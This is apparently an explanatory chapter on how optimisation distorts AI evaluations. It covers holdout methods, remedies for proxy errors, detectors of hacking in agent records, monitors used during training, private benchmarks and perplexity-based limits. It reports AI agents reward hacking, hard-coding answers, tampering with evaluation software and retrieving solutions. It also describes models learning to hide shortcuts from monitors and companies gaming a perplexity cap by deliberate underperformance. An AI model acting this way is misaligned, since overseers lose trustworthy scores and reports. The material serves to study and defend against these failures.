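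These figures ignore constants. The leaderboard attack described earlier, which combined 1,000 sets of random answers, gained 10 points rather than 30. Even so, the formulas imply that 1,000 adaptive queries need about 1.4 million questions to be as safe as 1,000 fixed queries with 10,000 questions.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed a way to get more use out of the same questions, called the reusable holdout. The analyst can examine a training set freely, but only an automatic procedure can see the holdout set. Each query goes through these steps:

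1. The procedure calculates the score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the procedure stops answering.

Therefore, only queries that reveal overfitting count against the analyst. If there are few of these, the error can stay close to the lower figure even after a very large number of queries.

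Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, from the same year, applies similar ideas to competition leaderboards, as Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation*. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. The random-answer attack depends on knowing which sets of answers scored slightly above 50%. With 10,000 questions and a step of 2 points, a random set has about one chance in 30,000 of reaching 52%, so the attacker would probably see the same number 1,000 times. An honest contestant who improved by 1 point would also see no change.

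Both methods protect against overfitting to a test set's particular questions, but neither helps if the questions measure the wrong thing or an agent can download the answers.

### How much a limit on distance guarantees

A developer can also limit how far optimisation moves the system from its starting behaviour. Wahi gives a bound on what this achieves. Let M be the range of the proxy's errors, from its worst underestimate to its worst overestimate. Then optimisation can change the average gap between proxy and target by at most

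M × √(KL / 2),

where KL is the KL divergence from the starting system. The proof has two steps. The average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of outputs. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this difference is at most √(KL / 2).

| Candidates in best-of-n | KL divergence | Bound on the change in the gap |
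|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 M |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 M |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 M |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.01 M |

The average error can never change by more than M, so the bound rules out very little at 16 candidates and nothing at 20. Pinsker's inequality is loose, but a tighter bound would help little, because the exact worst case for best-of-16 is still 0.78 M. It occurs when the proxy overrates the 17% of outputs with the highest scores and underrates the rest, because selection then raises the share of overrated outputs from 17% to 95%.

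The bound is more useful to a developer who knows that M is small, but knowing this requires evidence about the proxy's errors, not just about distance. The bound also doesn't apply to a limit on prompt edits, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot. Wahi adds that limiting the edits per round doesn't limit the total.

### What each remedy makes independent

Limiting distance and stopping early both leave the proxy's errors in place and only restrict how much optimisation can exploit them. Other remedies add evidence that the optimiser has not yet influenced. Wahi distinguishes new inputs from new evaluators. New questions can expose memorised answers but not a judge's bias, whereas a second judge can expose the bias but not the memorisation.

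| Remedy | What it makes independent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | The particular items | The same scorer makes the same mistakes |
| Private tests | The items, until they leak | The whole set may omit something important |
| A second evaluator | The errors peculiar to one scorer | Both scorers may overrate the same outputs |
| A panel of judges | The errors peculiar to each member | Language models share many errors |
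| Canaries (planted trick items) | The check for leaked answers | An exploit may leave the canaries alone |
| Limits on optimisation | Nothing | The proxy may be wrong about common outputs |
| Retrained reward models | The labels on newly optimised outputs | The people who label may share a bias, and new errors may appear elsewhere |

AI systems cannot yet write fresh questions well on their own. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to build benchmarks of ten tasks each and make them harder over ten rounds. Because an agent rewarded for difficulty could write impossible tasks, its own reference solution had to score at least 0.9, and a judge checked whether the tasks were valid and feasible. Models not used in building the benchmarks also attempted the tasks, to check whether the agent had only found weaknesses specific to the models it was working with.

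Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent built without help. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83 when a person gave the agent one sentence of direction, and 66 when a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. The unaided agent picked its own subject, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment also shows that a benchmark can have new questions without a new evaluator, since one model wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality.

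Hidden tests can have a similar weakness. In EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, a model judge detected hacking well and hidden tests added little. The benchmark hides a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, so the hidden tests have the same gaps as the visible ones. In three cases, Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were false alarms, honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. SpecBench's hidden tests are more informative because they combine features that the visible tests check separately.

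The model judge in EvilGenie reads the submitted code, so it can notice a list of memorised answers regardless of what the tests cover. But the dataset contained only 12 confirmed hacks, and GPT-5, as judge, missed two of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate from 2% to 48%. The researchers reviewed all the flagged solutions but only some of the others, so GPT-5 may have missed more.

A new evaluator is most useful when it uses different evidence from the existing ones. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team compares several judges for web pages. Judges that looked at the source code and still images encouraged models to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score. A second model reading the same code might well have favoured length too. For another judge, a program planned clicks and other actions, carried them out in a browser and recorded the result for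 the judge to score. Models trained with this judge got higher test scores, and their code did not keep growing.

Canaries test the evaluation itself rather than the quality of a model's work. In one of Wahi's systems, a canary is a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. Ordinary reasoning should not produce that answer, so a model that gives it may have seen the answer key. A matching answer should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the model could have reached the wrong answer by accident. Canaries also have to stay out of the main score, or the developer would be rewarding wrong answers.

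Retraining a reward model works best when people label the outputs that optimisation has produced. In Wahi's five-output example, the outputs that proxy A overrates make up 4% of ordinary outputs but 48% of those chosen by best-of-16. The developer can therefore audit the selected outputs to find many of these overrated outputs and correct their scores. Further optimisation may uncover other errors, so the labelling has to continue.

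### Finding exploits in long records

Checking only the finished product does not show how an agent produced it, so many developers have a model read the whole record of the agent's commands. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) applied a detector called HackDetect to 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. The researchers first compared its results with human labels on 53 runs. HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 runs in which an agent had copied an answer from a source, and it raised two false alarms.

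HackDetect's F1 score was 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of hacks caught. But a detector that flagged all 53 runs would also have scored 0.84, because most of the runs were hacks. Precision is more informative here, since HackDetect's was 0.94 and flagging every run would have given 0.72.

Finding the exact step where a hack occurs is harder than deciding whether a run contains one. HackBench, a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, has 41 records with natural hacks and 128 with synthetic ones. In a typical record, about one command in 264 is part of a hack. A detector that caught every such command but also flagged 1% of the honest ones would raise between two and three false alarms for each correct one, giving an F1 score of 0.43. Li and colleagues conclude that current research agents cannot locate hacks well enough. A person may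 still have to read much of a long record to confirm an alarm.

### Repairing an evaluator during training

Some evaluation flaws are simple to fix once found. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two AI models, reports that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to hacking through project histories left in the task files or web searches for solutions. The developers removed the histories, sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and used a judge to check their own results for remaining cases of hacking. Sharing the fixes helps later users of the benchmarks but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

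*The Verification Horizon* describes a repair process that continues throughout training. The Qwen Team had already used a fixed rule to block requests for published solutions, but agents can find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. In the new process, a monitor compares each run with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward for runs that match. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new shortcut more than once, the team adds the shortcut to the list for the next stage.

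The team also measured how often runs with each shortcut passed the tests. Agents retrieved a solution in 4% of runs, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs. They tampered with the evaluation software in 8% of runs, and 41% of those passed. Training is therefore more likely to reinforce retrieval than tampering, although agents may have tampered more on harder tasks, which would also lower the pass rate.

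The results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. A "clean" pass is one that did not trigger the monitor.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed cleanly | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Late in that model's training, the clean pass rate also dropped sharply, while the overall rate could stay high. This curve is fuller than those in most coding studies, but it shows growing reliance on shortcuts, not necessarily a loss of ability.

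The main weakness is that the same monitor sets the penalty and decides which passes are clean. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, the clean pass rate would rise. Training against a detector can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it. A stronger test would use a second monitor, or human reviewers who had no part in the training, to check a sample of the clean passes.

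The late drop supports the team's view that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. The study does not show that repairs will always come in time, because the reviewing agent has to recognise each new shortcut. Repairs could come too late if models improve at inventing shortcuts faster than reviewers improve at recognising them.

### Public and private benchmarks

Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal is modelled on the SAT, an American university admissions test whose makers hide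 the questions in use but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

They support the case for privacy with a comparison in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. If age made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the older ones is about 1 in 185,000. Memorisation is a natural explanation, though the recent problems may have been harder.

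Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI than in school exams. A pupil remembers a few questions, but a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the full text of every question each time someone tests the model. The company could record the questions, so a private test becomes less private with use.

One argument against secrecy is that a company that owns a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders cannot tell whether the questions favour its customers. Secrecy can also hide faulty questions. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found that nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to four of these nine problems but to only one of the other 145. If the problems had been private, outsiders might have seen a high rate of cheating without learning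 that some of the tests were wrong. Publishing the benchmark's design would not have exposed these faults, and releasing the questions after they were retired would have done so only after people had relied on the scores.

*Strategic Evaluation* makes a different objection to fixed benchmarks. Even if no questions leak, developers who know which kinds of task count will concentrate on them and neglect the rest. A fresh set of mathematics problems prevents memorisation, but it still rewards a developer for improving a model's mathematics while neglecting, say, a less common language.

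Suppose a developer has 12 units of effort to divide among four tasks that matter equally to society, and performance on each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluator announces which two tasks it will test, the developer spends 6 units on each of them, and average performance across all four is 1.22. If the developer thinks all four are equally likely to be tested, it spends 3 units on each, and the average is 1.73.

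This works as long as the developer believes that any of the four tasks might appear, even if the evaluator doesn't know about all of them. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows about only two tasks will go back to preparing for those two. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator picks one task at random, the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the real importance of each task. Here B is the largest possible difference between two models on a single task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Since the loss can never exceed B, the theorem is informative only if the distance is below a quarter.

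Developers also learn from experience. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round, then after t rounds the bound on the loss is 4B × kt / (kt + F), where F is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, the bound exceeds B in the 17th round and no longer guarantees anything. Revealing one task per round delays this until the 134th round, but a score based on one task is very noisy.

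Truong and colleagues propose to keep changing what the test covers by finding and adding neglected tasks. In their simulations, the loss grew steadily when the evaluator never added such tasks, but peaked and then shrank when it did. The worst policy was to publish many tasks and update them rarely, which they say many benchmarks do by default. The simulated developers chose between points in an eight-dimensional space of skills fitted to real exam data, so the results show that the argument is coherent but don't measure how strongly real companies respond.

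Users' complaints can reveal tasks that a benchmark leaves out. *The Verification Horizon* reports that engineers using a coding assistant gave negative feedback in 20% of their follow-up messages and positive feedback in only 3.5%. However, complaints can only reveal failures that existing users recognise.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

A proposal from November 2026 would put a much older measure, log-perplexity, under a new kind of optimisation pressure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log p over a sample of text it has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

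In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

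*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure continued to track progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that.

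This record comes from a period when developers wanted the lowest possible loss, because a lower loss usually meant a better model. Under a limit, a company would want its model to be more capable than its loss suggests. The relationship between loss and capability could then break down, as Goodhart warned, because people would be using the measure for control.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied in December with the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they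 could use the time to find better ways to train models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much pretraining loss can leave out, since their losses were roughly the same but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

A company could get around a limit on pre-training perplexity without a new training method. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that perplexity can be gamed because a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose 0.3% of tokens contain a Z and a company trains its model to give each of them a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. This adds about 0.15 to the average loss, enough to hide almost a year of progress at the recent rate, while leaving the model nearly as useful. An auditor who checked which tokens caused the loss would notice at once, but a company could spread the extra loss more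 evenly.

Differences in how companies divide text into tokens can distort comparisons of average loss per token, even without cheating. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 910, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,690, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

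The usual remedies need adjusting for a measure that companies want to keep high. Keeping the test text secret normally prevents training on the test, but companies would have no reason to do that here, since it would lower the loss and bring them closer to the limit. Retesting on new text would not expose the missing letter either, because the model would avoid it there too. A second measure, such as a test of the model's abilities after reinforcement learning, would help more. Such a test would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3, though a company could train a model to do badly on it too.

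Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least sets a definite number. They see it as one possible part of a wider set of rules. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so the objections are strongest against a version that uses perplexity alone.
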